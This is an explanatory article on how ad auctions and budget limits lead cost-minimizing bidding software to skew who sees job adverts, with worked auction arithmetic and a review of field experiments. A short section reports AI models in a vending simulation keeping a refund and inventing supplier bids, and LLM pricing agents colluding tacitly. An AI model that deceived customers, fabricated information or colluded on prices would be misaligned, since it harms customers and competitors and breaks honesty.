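# How market prices pass other people's preferences to cost-minimizing AI agents

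## What does it mean for other people's preferences to reach an agent through prices?

Companies and households are handing more of their buying, bidding and hiring to software that looks for the lowest price. Prices depend on what everyone else in a market wants, so other people's preferences can change what the software does even though nobody wrote them into its instructions. Lambrecht and Tucker (2016), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, documented this with an advert for careers in science and engineering that was meant for both men and women, but that more men saw. Other advertisers especially want to reach young women, which makes it expensive to show them adverts, so software designed to get the most views for the money bought cheaper views from men.

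The rival advertisers didn't need to have any opinion about women in engineering. Women cost more to reach because they make more of the household purchasing decisions, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. A firm selling washing powder could therefore help keep an engineering advert off a woman's screen without knowing the advert existed.

### Terms

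An *optimizing agent* is a system that chooses whichever actions score best on a stated objective, such as a travel app told to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the traveller. Principals rarely manage to state everything they care about. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare this problem to writing contracts, which never cover every case. A traveller who asks only for the cheapest flight may get a 4 a.m. departure with two changes, because the request didn't mention departure time or changes. When the objective leaves a choice open, the agent picks the cheaper option, so prices settle questions the principal never considered.

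Few people let an AI agent pay for things yet. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Automated buying is much further along in advertising. Whenever a space opens on somebody's screen, advertising platforms hold an *auction*, a sale to the highest bidder. *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2024) describes *auto-bidding*, in which the advertiser names an audience, a budget and a goal such as views or clicks, and the platform's software places the bids. Most of the evidence on how prices affect automated buyers therefore comes from advertising.

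An *impression* is one showing of an advert, and *reach* is the number of different people who saw it. A commuter who walks past the same poster on ten mornings accounts for ten impressions and adds one person to its reach. *Skew* is a difference between the audience an advert reached and the audience the advertiser wanted. If an advertiser wanted half men and half women but got 60% men, the audience is skewed, whatever the cause.

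A *price-taker* is a buyer or seller too small to move the market price. A driver buying petrol is one, since the station will charge the same price whether or not they fill up. An agent that shops for one household, or bids for one modest advertising campaign, is normally a price-taker.

The last two terms describe how one person's choices affect somebody else, and a music festival in a small town illustrates both. The festival raises hotel prices, so a visitor who has come for a funeral pays more for a room. This is a *pecuniary externality*, an effect that works only through prices. The festival also keeps neighbours awake until two in the morning, and the ticket price doesn't include their lost sleep. This is an *unpriced harm*, which economists usually call a technological or technical externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the traditional example of pollution,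 where a factory counts its own costs but not those of the homeowner near the smokestack.

### Three routes from other people to the agent

In **crowding out**, other people's demand for a good raises its price, so the agent buys less of it. Suppose a school tells an agent to buy as many portions of fruit as it can for £100. Strawberries cost 50p a portion because so many people want them, and bananas cost 20p. The agent buys 500 portions of bananas, even though nobody told it that the pupils prefer bananas and they may well not.

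A price-taking agent ends up with less of what other people want and more of what they leave behind. The more other people want strawberries, the fewer the school gets. The job advert reached fewer women because other advertisers valued women highly, and if those advertisers had lost interest, the software would have shown the advert to more women. By contrast, a music service that recommends whatever is popular copies its users' tastes, so it recommends a song more when demand for it rises.

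Displacement also requires a substitute that meets the agent's objective. An agent told to buy insulin will buy it at almost any price, because nothing else meets its objective. An agent told to buy "portions of fruit" or "views" will switch to cheaper ones, because its objective counts every portion or view as equally good. That may be sensible for fruit. But in the job advert case, the objective treated views by men and women as interchangeable when the principal did not, so the difference in price determined who saw the advert.

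The other bidders can come from an unrelated trade. In a two-advertiser example in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, one advertiser wants to reach men and women and the other wants only women. Their competition raises the price of reaching women, so if the first advertiser bids the same amount for everybody, it loses more of the auctions for women and ends up reaching mostly men. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) extends the point to parents. Two equally qualified software engineers may see very different numbers of job adverts if one has children and sellers of children's products are bidding for that person's attention. The audience for the job advert can therefore be skewed even if each advertiser individually treats people fairly.

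**Undervaluation** occurs when other people place too low a value on something and the agent therefore pays or charges less for it. Suppose that most employers in a town turn away bookkeepers with foreign accents. Those bookkeepers get fewer offers, so they accept lower wages, and an agent told to fill a post as cheaply as possible offers them less than it would offer anyone else for the same work. The agent has no prejudice of its own and may even hire these bookkeepers first because they accept less, so counting hires alone would not reveal the harm, which is their lower pay. The same can happen when an agent sells something. If buyers avoid a street because of who lives there, an agent that values houses from recent sales will set a low asking price on that street, and its principal, the seller, will get less money.

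Crowding out therefore steers the agent away from people whom others value highly, who can miss an opportunity, while undervaluation steers it towards people whom others undervalue, who can get poor terms. An agent that sees only the going rate cannot tell whether there is a good reason for it. A low wage offer may reflect a worker's weak bookkeeping or a town's dislike of their accent.

When nobody pays for a harm, the option that causes it is too cheap and the agent buys too much of it. Suppose one haulier charges £100 for a delivery and runs old diesel lorries that do £30 of damage to the health of people along the route. Another charges £110 and does no such damage. An agent told to minimize cost picks the first. Its principal saves £10 and the residents lose £30, so together they are £20 worse off than if the agent had picked the second. Helbling argues more generally that when producers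 face only their private costs, society gets more of a polluting good than it would choose if it counted all the costs.

In the strawberry and bookkeeper cases, prices reflect other people's wants and dislikes, and the agent reacts to them. The residents also have a preference, for clean air, but the haulier's price doesn't reflect it, so the agent doesn't react to it. This distinction matters to economists, who worry far less about effects that work only through prices, because the seller usually gains what the buyer loses when a price rises.

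### Bias learned from data, loopholes and collusion

A skewed audience or an odd purchase does not show what caused it. When Scientific American asked Facebook about the job advert, the company's vice president of ads, Rob Goldman, replied that campaigns may reach more men or more women for many reasons, including how people respond and the demand from other advertisers. That is true, and it is also convenient for the platform. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) treats competition from other advertisers and more men being online that day as two of several factors that could explain away a skew that the platform's own algorithm caused.

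**Learned bias** comes from the records used to train a system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a widely used American health algorithm that selected patients for extra support and favoured white patients over Black patients because it used healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm learned this bias from past spending, not from prices it faced as a buyer. Training it on a direct measure of illness would have changed its ranking of patients, but a change in current medical prices would not.

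In advertising, the two causes operate together. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, list three main drivers of skew: the platform's predictions of who will find an advert relevant, competition between advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the first two on Facebook by running the same advert to the same target audience and changing only the daily budget, from $1 up to $50. The people who saw it went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. The advert's content cannot explain this change, which probably happened because an advert with a small budget loses the auctions for women.

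Ali and colleagues then did the reverse, running adverts for eleven kinds of job at the same time, targeted at the same audience and with the same bidding strategy. The people who saw the adverts for lumber jobs were over 90% male, while those who saw the adverts for janitor jobs were over 65% female. Since all the adverts faced the same rival bidders, competition could have skewed the whole set towards men or towards women, but it could not have made the adverts differ from one another. Only their content differed, so the platform must have been acting on it. The researchers also made photographs so transparent that a person saw only a blank white square. Facebook still showed the "masculine" squares to more men than it did the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have been responding to the pictures, which suggests that the platform classified the images automatically.

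Facebook allocates ad space using both advertisers' bids and its own estimates of how relevant each advert is and how likely people are to respond. An advert it rates as relevant costs less to deliver, so a learned prediction can affect the price. An advertiser may find women expensive to reach because rivals are bidding for them, or because the platform expects women to ignore the advert and gives no discount. A bidding agent that sees only the final cost would behave identically in both cases. To learn which it is, someone outside the platform has to vary the budget and the content separately, as Ali and colleagues did.

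**Loophole-seeking** is a different failure, in which the agent scores well on its objective by doing something the principal would have forbidden if asked. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a simulation in which AI models each ran a vending business for a year. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 made the most money. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired chocolate bar, the model agreed and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record in a newer run of the test while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

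Loopholes and price effects both arise from something the principal left out of the objective. But withholding a refund is profitable regardless of what other people in the market want. We can tell the two apart by holding the instructions fixed and changing the prices. If reaching women cost the same as reaching men, crowding out would disappear from the job advert, but no change in chocolate prices would make a refund profitable to an agent that counts only its balance. The agent's conduct is a second clue. The advertising software made only ordinary bids, and an auditor reading its log would find no lie or broken promise.

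In **collusion**, the price is high because sellers avoid competing with each other, not because many buyers want something scarce, as in crowding out. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of AI agents set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The instructions told each agent, in plain language, to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. They soon arrived at prices well above the competitive level, and one version of the instructions led to profits close to those of a single monopolist. These agents were not price-takers, because they set the prices themselves.

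Evidence of collusion has to come from the sellers' behavior, because a buying agent would respond to collusive prices by cutting back exactly as it does when other customers outbid it. Its purchase records alone could not show whether high prices came from popular demand or a cartel. Fish and colleagues compared the selling agents' prices with the price each firm would choose if it cared only about the current round and took its rival's price as given. In the sequence of moves, they also found a pattern of reward and punishment, in which an agent answered a rival's low price with several rounds of low prices and the punishment weakened over time. Finally, they rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

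## How does a cost-minimizing bidder come to avoid the people others want to reach?

Crowding out can happen even when a bidding program offers the same amount for every viewer. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019) call this effect *competitive spillover* in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*. Simple arithmetic explains the effect and why a program with a limited budget would bid the same for everyone.

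### One auction

Suppose a woman scrolling through Instagram reaches a spot where an advert could go. According to Instagram's *How Instagram ads use machine learning*, the platform gathers the adverts whose chosen audience includes her, scores each one, and shows her the highest-scoring one. The score depends partly on how the platform expects her to respond, but it is easier to begin with an auction in which only money counts.

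Three advertisers want the spot. A washing powder brand bids 7 cents, an employer with an engineering vacancy bids 4 cents and a shoe shop bids 3 cents. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the washing powder brand wins and pays 4 cents. The employer pays nothing and its advert doesn't appear. A moment later a man reaches a similar spot. The washing powder brand isn't interested in him and doesn't bid, so the employer wins with the same 4-cent bid and pays 3 cents, the amount the shoe shop bid.

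In this kind of auction, the winner pays a price set by someone else's bid, so a bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins. A bidder with plenty of money therefore does best to bid what the impression is worth to it. If it bid less, it would pay the same price when it won, but would sometimes miss an impression worth more than the price. If it bid more, it would sometimes pay more than the impression was worth. Economists call such an auction *truthful*.

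An advertiser that bids truthfully can lose every impression from one group, even with an unlimited budget. Nasr and Tschantz (2019), in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, imagine an advertiser that values an impression at 20 whether the viewer is a man or a woman. Its rivals value impressions from men at 5 on average and from women at 21. If the rivals' bids barely vary, the advertiser reaches all of the men and none of the women, even though its bid for women is only 1 below the rivals' average.

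### The best plan for a limited budget

Most advertisers do have a budget, and if they bid the full worth of every impression they may run out of money early. They have to choose which impressions to buy. To write the choice down, number the impressions on offer from 1 upwards. For impression i:

- vᵢ is its value to the advertiser. An advertiser that simply wants the most views counts every impression as 1.
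- pᵢ is its price, which in a second-price auction is the highest rival bid.
- xᵢ is 1 if the advertiser wins the impression and 0 if it loses.

The symbol Σ means "add up over all impressions", and B is the budget. The advertiser wants to maximize the total value it wins, Σ vᵢxᵢ, while keeping its total spending, Σ pᵢxᵢ, within B.

The usual method is to move the budget limit into the objective by attaching a penalty, λ, to each cent spent. Mathematicians call the resulting expression a *Lagrangian*. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), a paper on automated bidding for content promotion, uses one of this form:

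L = Σ vᵢxᵢ − λ(Σ pᵢxᵢ − B) = λB + Σ (vᵢ − λpᵢ)xᵢ

Here λ is the *shadow price* of the budget, the number of extra impressions the advertiser would get if its budget grew by one cent. The term λB doesn't depend on what the advertiser buys, so only the sum on the right matters. That sum has one term per impression, so the advertiser can decide on each impression separately. Winning impression i adds vᵢ − λpᵢ to the sum, so it is worth winning whenever pᵢ is below vᵢ/λ.

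The advertiser doesn't know pᵢ in advance, but if it bids vᵢ/λ, it wins exactly the impressions whose price is below that bid. Since every vᵢ equals 1 here, the best bid is 1/λ for every viewer. The bid doesn't depend on the viewer's sex or on how many rivals want to reach her. Those factors affect only the price, and therefore whether the bid wins.

In a truthful auction, a bidder with the right λ wins the same impressions it would have picked if it had known all the prices beforehand. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), gives this general result.

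An example shows why equal bids get the employer the most impressions for its money. Suppose it bid 5 cents to show its ad to a woman and 3 cents to show it to a man. It would reach some women at nearly 5 cents each while passing over men at 3.5 cents. By giving up three of those women, it could save almost 15 cents and reach four of the men for 14. Swaps like this remain available until the two bids are equal. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) proves the result in much the same way, by raising the bid from zero so that the bidder always buys the impression with the lowest cost per unit of value next. An advertiser that wants to reach equal numbers of men and women has to bid more for women, so it gets fewer impressions for its money.

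The proof assumes that each impression is a tiny part of the campaign, so a few cents left over at the end don't matter. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) gives this as the reason uniform bidding is so common in practice. Uniform bidding also does fairly well in more complicated settings, such as search advertising, where advertisers bid on keywords whose costs and clicks can interact. *Budget Optimization in Search-Based Advertising Auctions* shows that choosing at random between two uniform bids can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable result there.

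### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 impressions of men and 10,000 of women come up for auction in a day. In each auction, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents for men and anything from 0 to 20 cents for women.

*Bidding Machine* (2018) gives two formulas for working out what any bid b will achieve. The chance of winning is the chance that the highest rival bid falls below b. The average price paid is the average of only those highest rival bids that fall below b, because the employer pays nothing for the auctions it loses. When the highest rival bids are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum M, the chance of winning is b/M and the average price is b/2.

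If the employer bids 4 cents for everybody, it wins 4/10 of the auctions for men and 4/20 of the auctions for women. That gives it 4,000 impressions of men and 2,000 of women. It pays 2 cents on average in both groups, so the 6,000 impressions cost $120.

The employer pays the same average price for men and women because b/2 doesn't depend on M. The extra competition for women shows up only in the auctions the employer lost, which number 8,000 for women and 6,000 for men. If the employer compared only the prices it paid, it would conclude that men and women cost the same, even though the highest rival bid averages 5 cents for a man and 10 cents for a woman. The employer might not be able to look up the lost auctions either. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta generally bids on advertisers' behalf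 and doesn't disclose the bids or the cost of individual users.

At a bid of 4 cents, λ is a quarter of an impression per cent, or 25 per dollar. Another dollar would therefore buy about 17 more impressions of men and 8 of women. The first 120 dollars bought 50 impressions each on average, but the employer has already taken the cheapest ones. This is what happens as it raises its bid:

| Bid for everybody | Men won | Women won | Share of men | Total cost | Average price, men | Average price, women |
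|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 67% | $120 | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| 10 cents | 10,000 | 5,000 | 67% | $750 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| 12 cents | 10,000 | 6,000 | 62.5% | $860 | 5 cents | 6 cents |
| 20 cents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | $1,500 | 5 cents | 10 cents |

Raising the bid from 4 to 10 cents costs the employer another $630 and does not reduce the skew. The share of men starts to fall only above 10 cents, when the employer has bought every available impression among men and can spend more only on women. At 20 cents it wins every impression and the skew disappears, but it spends 12.5 times its original budget on 3.3 times as many impressions. It also pays twice as much to reach a woman as to reach a man, which is the largest the price difference gets.

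Under the "lowest cost" option described in Meta's *Bid Strategy*, updated in June 2026, Meta bids automatically for the cheapest results. The page warns advertisers that costs can rise as a campaign uses up the cheapest opportunities or as its budget grows, but it doesn't warn them about who gets left out. In the example, the cheapest opportunities are mostly opportunities to reach men.

### More rivals, not richer ones

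The skew stays flat between 4 and 10 cents because rival bids are spread evenly down to zero in both groups. Real bids needn't follow that pattern. Suppose one rival bids between 0 and 10 cents for everybody, and a second rival does the same but only for women. Each bid for a woman comes from the same range as the bids for men, but the employer has to beat two rivals to win a woman. If it has a 40% chance of winning a man, its chance of winning a woman is 40% × 40% = 16%.

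A bid of 1 cent now wins 1,000 men and 100 women, an audience that is 91% male. A bid of 4 cents lowers the share of men to 71%, and a bid of 8 cents lowers it to 56%. This gradual decline looks more like what Ali and colleagues saw on Facebook when they raised an advert's daily budget. The average prices are no longer equal. At a bid of 4 cents, the employer pays an average of 2 cents for a man and about 2.7 cents for a woman. That 0.7-cent gap still understates the difference in competition, because the highest rival bid averages about 1.7 cents more for women than for men.

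Both versions of the example treat the rivals' bids as fixed, which is reasonable for a single price-taking employer. But many of those bids come from software spending somebody else's budget. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, model the whole market as a set of buyers with budgets, where prices adjust until demand matches the supply of slots. One employer that bids more for women can expect to reach more of them at roughly today's prices, but if every employer did so at once, they would push the price up for each other.

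### What the example leaves out

Platforms rarely have equal numbers of men and women available. Suppose there were 10,000 impressions of men and 20,000 of women. At 4 cents, the employer would win 4,000 of each, so its audience would be half men and half women. Yet an impression of a woman would still be half as likely to go to the employer as an impression of a man. We therefore need to compare the share of men in an audience with the share of men among the people who could have seen the advert.

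The employer doesn't know λ when the day begins, so the software has to find it by trial and error, a process called pacing. *Guiding the Recommender* explains that the software raises λ when the campaign is spending too fast, which lowers the bid, and reduces λ when it is spending too slowly. With $120 to spread over 20,000 auctions, the target is an average of 0.6 cents per auction, including those the campaign loses. Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes a default setting that enters an advert into every relevant auction and adjusts its bid over the day to keep delivery smooth.

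This can change who sees the advert. In the extreme case, all the men are online in the morning and all the women in the evening. Software that set aside $60 for each half of the day would bid about 3.5 cents in the morning and 4.9 cents in the evening. It would show the advert to roughly 3,460 men and 2,450 women, so the share of men would fall from 67% to 59%. Meta also offers accelerated delivery, which bids the maximum from the start and can use up the budget before the day ends. If that happened by noon in this example, no women would see the advert.

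In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so bidders have a reason to offer less than an impression is worth to them. How much less depends on the rival bids they expect. Aggarwal and colleagues note that Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019 and that Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) cites a proof that uniform bidding is optimal if and only if the auction is truthful. First-price auctions aren't truthful, so the derivation above doesn't carry over to them in general.

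The skew can carry over to a first-price auction, though. If the rivals in the first example kept their bids unchanged, a uniform bid would still be the employer's best choice, because those bids happen to be evenly spread. With $120, the employer would bid about 2.8 cents and reach around 2,830 men and 1,410 women. It would get fewer impressions than before, but two thirds would still go to men.

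Many advertisers want clicks and not just views, so the value vᵢ becomes the chance that a viewer clicks. The best bid is still vᵢ/λ, which is now the same per click for everybody but varies per impression with the chance of a click. Suppose men click on the engineering advert 1% of the time and women 2%. With $120, the employer should bid about $2.83 per click, or 2.83 cents for an impression of a man and 5.66 cents for an impression of a woman. It wins about 2,830 impressions of each.

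Women still cost more to reach, but their higher click rate now justifies the price. This plan should yield about 85 clicks, compared with 80 from bidding 4 cents for everybody. The skew vanishes here because women's click rate and the competition for them are both exactly twice as high as men's. If women clicked only 1.5 times as often, the audience would still be mostly male.

### The platform's ranking formula

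Meta builds expected clicks into the auction itself. Imana and colleagues give the score that decides which advert wins:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The *estimated action rate* is the platform's prediction of how likely this viewer is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. The *ad quality score* rates the advert's content, and Instagram says it takes into account whether people hide the advert and whether it uses sensationalized language. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, gives an advert's total score more briefly as an advertiser bid plus a quality bid. The advertiser bid is the money value of one impression, which for an advertiser seeking clicks is the bid per click multiplied by the chance of a click. Google's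 search advertising is similar in that an advert's position depends on its quality and the context of the search as well as on the bid, according to Google's *The ad auction*.

A higher predicted click rate can make up for a higher price. Suppose the employer bids $2 per click, ignoring quality for now. The platform predicts that a certain man has a 2% chance of clicking, so the advert scores 4 cents and beats the best rival, which scores 3 cents. For a certain woman, the best rival scores 6 cents. The employer loses if the platform predicts a 2% chance for her too, but wins with the same bid if it predicts 3.5%, because the advert then scores 7 cents.

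The woman's break-even click rate is 3%. That is only one and a half times the man's rate, even though rivals score twice as high for her, because the employer's score for the man was slightly higher than it needed to be. A quality score worth 1 cent would lower her break-even rate to 2.5%.

The formula can also make the woman more expensive to reach. If the platform predicts only a 1% chance that she will click, the advert scores 2 cents, and without help from the quality score the employer would have to bid more than $6 per click to reach her. If that prediction is too low, a woman who would have been keen on the job can miss the advert.

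The effective bid also depends on the advertiser's goal. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the company calculates it from the advertiser's bid and the probability of achieving that goal. An advertiser that asks for clicks has a higher effective bid for women if the platform expects them to click more. But an advertiser that asks only for impressions achieves its goal whenever the advert appears, whoever sees it. Women's greater interest in the job would not raise its effective bid, so it would again offer the same few cents for everybody.

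## What did the field tests of job adverts find?

The idea that rival advertisers can crowd women out of a job advert's audience comes from a test that Lambrecht and Tucker ran with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). Their advert had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". They ran a separate Facebook campaign in each of 191 countries and asked Facebook to show the advert to men and women aged 18 and over.

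The website at first bid up to 20 cents per click. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. In 29 countries the advert hadn't reached that many people after a week, so the website raised its maximum bid there to as much as 60 cents. These tended to be wealthy countries, such as the United States and Switzerland, where advertising costs more.

Facebook showed the advert about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Men saw it more in every age group, and the gap was widest between 25 and 54:

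| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra views by men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

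These figures understate the gap in reach, because women who saw the advert tended to see it more often than men who did. An average of 616 people saw the advert in each group of the same age range, sex and country. After allowing for age and country, this number was 228 lower for groups of women than for groups of men.

### Clicks, users and culture

Women clicked on the advert more often than men at every age, so click rates alone gave a system looking for clicks no reason to favour men. Averaged over all the campaigns, the click rate was 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men. The researchers also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, on a scale from 1 to 5. Men averaged 2.05 and women 2.11, a difference small enough to be chance.

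Men and women clicked almost the same number of times, 3,570 and 3,507 respectively. Perhaps Facebook was aiming for equal numbers of clicks and needed fewer views to get them from women. But clicks varied widely by age, with 2,327 from people aged 18 to 24 and only 628 from people over 65. Lambrecht and Tucker reasoned that a system that balanced clicks between the sexes would probably balance them across age groups too.

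The click rates rule out an accurate prediction that women would be less interested. Facebook could still have wrongly predicted that engineering careers would appeal mostly to men, because it has to rank a new advert before anybody has clicked on it.

Women did not seem to be in short supply either. They made up 54% of Facebook's American users, and they posted comments and liked posts more often than men. Facebook's planning tool counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, against 26 million men. However, men held 56% of Facebook profiles worldwide and also received 56% of the advert's views. The researchers put more weight on activity, since 59% of active users were women. A worldwide total can't show whether women were in short supply, because the mix of users differs between countries. But the gap in views between men and women was about as large in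 richer countries as in poorer ones, which makes a shortage of women online in developing countries a less likely explanation.

Facebook's system might also have picked up local attitudes about who should have a career. To test this, Lambrecht and Tucker compared the gap with World Bank data on women's employment, girls' primary and secondary schooling, and equal treatment in law and public institutions. None of these measures predicted where the gap would be larger. This is fairly weak evidence, because the equal-treatment index covered only 42 countries and the researchers grouped countries without data with the low scorers. If many of the missing countries treat women well, that grouping would hide a real difference.

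### What rivals were willing to pay

Competition from other advertisers was the remaining explanation. Facebook used to suggest how much to bid for a given age group and sex in a given country, and Lambrecht and Tucker collected these suggestions separately from the campaign. The suggested bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women than for men.

The extra amount for women varied by age, and competition fits the broad pattern better than it fits each age group. The extra was about 13 cents at 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44, where the advert reached far more men, and only 2 cents at 18 to 24, where the gap in views was smallest. This is what crowding out predicts. But at 45 to 54 the extra was just 3 cents, and men still got 37% more views than women. Over 55 it was higher, at 8 cents, though the gap in views was smaller. The estimate for ages 25 to 34 is also imprecise.

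Separate data from an online retailer suggest why advertisers would pay more to reach women. The retailer, which sold goods such as coat racks, picture frames and skateboard decks, had run matching adverts aimed separately at men and women. Women who clicked were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their basket, and the difference was largest among younger people. A shop that earns more from a woman's click can afford to bid more for it. However, the data cover only one retailer, and the researchers didn't know how many of its customers were women to begin with.

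The careers website paid an average of 12.086 cents for a click from a man and 12.087 cents for a click from a woman. These nearly equal prices seem to contradict the claim that women were more expensive to reach.

As in the worked example, the average price covers only the auctions the bidder won. The website's maximum bid was 20 cents for both sexes, so women whom rivals valued highly were missing from both its average price and its audience. Facebook's suggested bids don't have this problem because they didn't depend on the website's limit.

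The price per click was the same for men and women, but women clicked more often, so each view by a woman cost more. Multiplying the average price per click by the overall click rates gives about 17 cents per thousand views for men and 21 cents for women. These figures are rough because prices and click rates varied between countries, but the difference is in the same direction as in the suggested bids.

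None of this proves that rivals outbid the website for women, because the average price would also have been equal without extra competition for them. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see how Facebook's algorithm worked or how it calculated its suggested bids, and they call their evidence on rivals' bidding "suggestive rather than conclusive". They tested only one advert and say they can't tell how far the algorithm itself was biased.

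If the competition explanation is right, a regulator inspecting the algorithm would have found only a program trying to keep advertisers' costs down, which seems harmless unless you know what other advertisers pay for women's attention. The result also runs against Gary Becker's argument that competition should limit discrimination in hiring. Becker reasoned that a group prejudiced employers avoid is cheaper to hire, so unprejudiced employers profit by hiring its members. In the advertising case, the group that misses out is more expensive to reach, so an advertiser that cares only about costs has a reason to leave it out.

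### Google, Instagram and Twitter

The same researchers then ran similar adverts in the United States on three other platforms, spending between $100 and $181 on each. All three showed the advert to more men than women. Dividing the spending by the number of views gives the cost of reaching each sex:

| Platform | Views by men | Views by women | Men's share | Cost per 1,000 views, men | Cost per 1,000 views, women |
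|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 59% | $1.84 | $3.42 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 86% | $5.61 | $4.70 |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | 56% | $0.71 | $0.59 |

The result from Google, which places adverts on other companies' websites, looks most like crowding out. Women clicked on the advert in 1.71% of their views and men in 0.97%, yet men saw it more, and a view by a woman cost nearly twice as much.

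Instagram was the only platform where men clicked more than women, at 0.59% against 0.27%. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that this may have made the skew worse. They also note that a click from a woman cost far more, at $1.74 compared with 95 cents for a man. But views by women were slightly cheaper than views by men, so their clicks cost more only because women clicked less often. This looks more like the platform steering the advert towards people likely to click than like rival advertisers bidding up the price of reaching women. The numbers are tiny, though, since 0.27% of 1,560 views is about four clicks.

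Views by women cost less than views by men on Twitter too. This doesn't rule out competition as the cause of the skew, since the average price again leaves out every auction the advert lost. The extra tests make it less likely that a quirk of Facebook's system caused the skew, although Instagram belongs to Facebook and uses a similar advertising platform. They provide less evidence about what the cause was.

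### Changing only the budget

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation more directly with the budget experiment described earlier, in which the men's share of the audience fell as the budget rose. They ran several copies of the advert at each of six budgets from $1 to $50 a day.

They did this twice. In the first version, the advert could go to any adult Facebook user in the United States. In the second, they generated lists of random phone numbers and had Facebook match them to accounts, so that copies of the advert would go to separate groups and not bid against each other. The correlation between the budget and the share of men was −0.88 in the first version and −0.73 in the second, where −1 would mean the points fell exactly on a downward line. Chance would produce a correlation as strong as the first less than once in 100,000 tries, and one as strong as the second less than once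 in 1,000.

Because the researchers changed only the budget, this experiment is the best evidence that price affects who sees an advert. About 46% of American Facebook users were men, according to the figures in Lambrecht and Tucker, so an advert with no skew would reach slightly more women than men. The adverts with the largest budgets came close to this, with audiences that were under 45% male.

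Facebook was looking for people who would click, and an advert with a $50 budget collects clicks much faster than one with a $1 budget, so Facebook could have learned more about who liked the $50 advert. The budget experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra learning from that of greater bidding power, although bidding power is the simpler explanation for such a regular decline.

### Holding the competition equal

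To study the effect of content, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and ran different adverts side by side. On average, the audience for a bodybuilding advert was over 75% male, and the audience for a cosmetics advert was over 90% female. Changing the content therefore moved the share of men by more than 65 percentage points, compared with a little over 10 for changing the budget. The researchers picked these topics because they expected them to appeal to different sexes, so the comparison shows how strong the effect of content can be rather than its usual strength.

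Most of this effect came from the picture. With a blank image and no text, only the web address distinguished the two adverts, and their audiences were 48% and 40% male. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but adding the pictures restored almost the whole gap. When the researchers put the bodybuilding picture on the cosmetics advert, its audience was split almost evenly between men and women.

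One trial tested whether Facebook learned this from viewers' reactions or decided it in advance. The researchers ran both adverts for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the two audiences had reversed. Men's and women's click rates hadn't changed noticeably, so clicks don't explain the switch.

The nearly invisible pictures described earlier provide stronger evidence. Among all American users, the "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, and the "feminine" pictures reached one that was 44% male. The visible versions produced practically the same split, so for these adverts Facebook's automatic analysis of the picture was enough to create the whole difference.

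The effect carried over to adverts for real opportunities. Besides the lumber and janitor jobs already mentioned, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female in the most extreme case, and adverts for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience in which white and Black voters lived in different areas, and inferred race from location. The audiences for housing adverts differed little by sex but considerably by race, with some adverts reaching an audience that was 72% Black and others one that was 51% Black.

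The adverts in each comparison faced the same rival bidders, so competition can't explain the differences between them. Ali and colleagues caution that their results describe their own adverts and that another employer's lumber advert might reach a different audience.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

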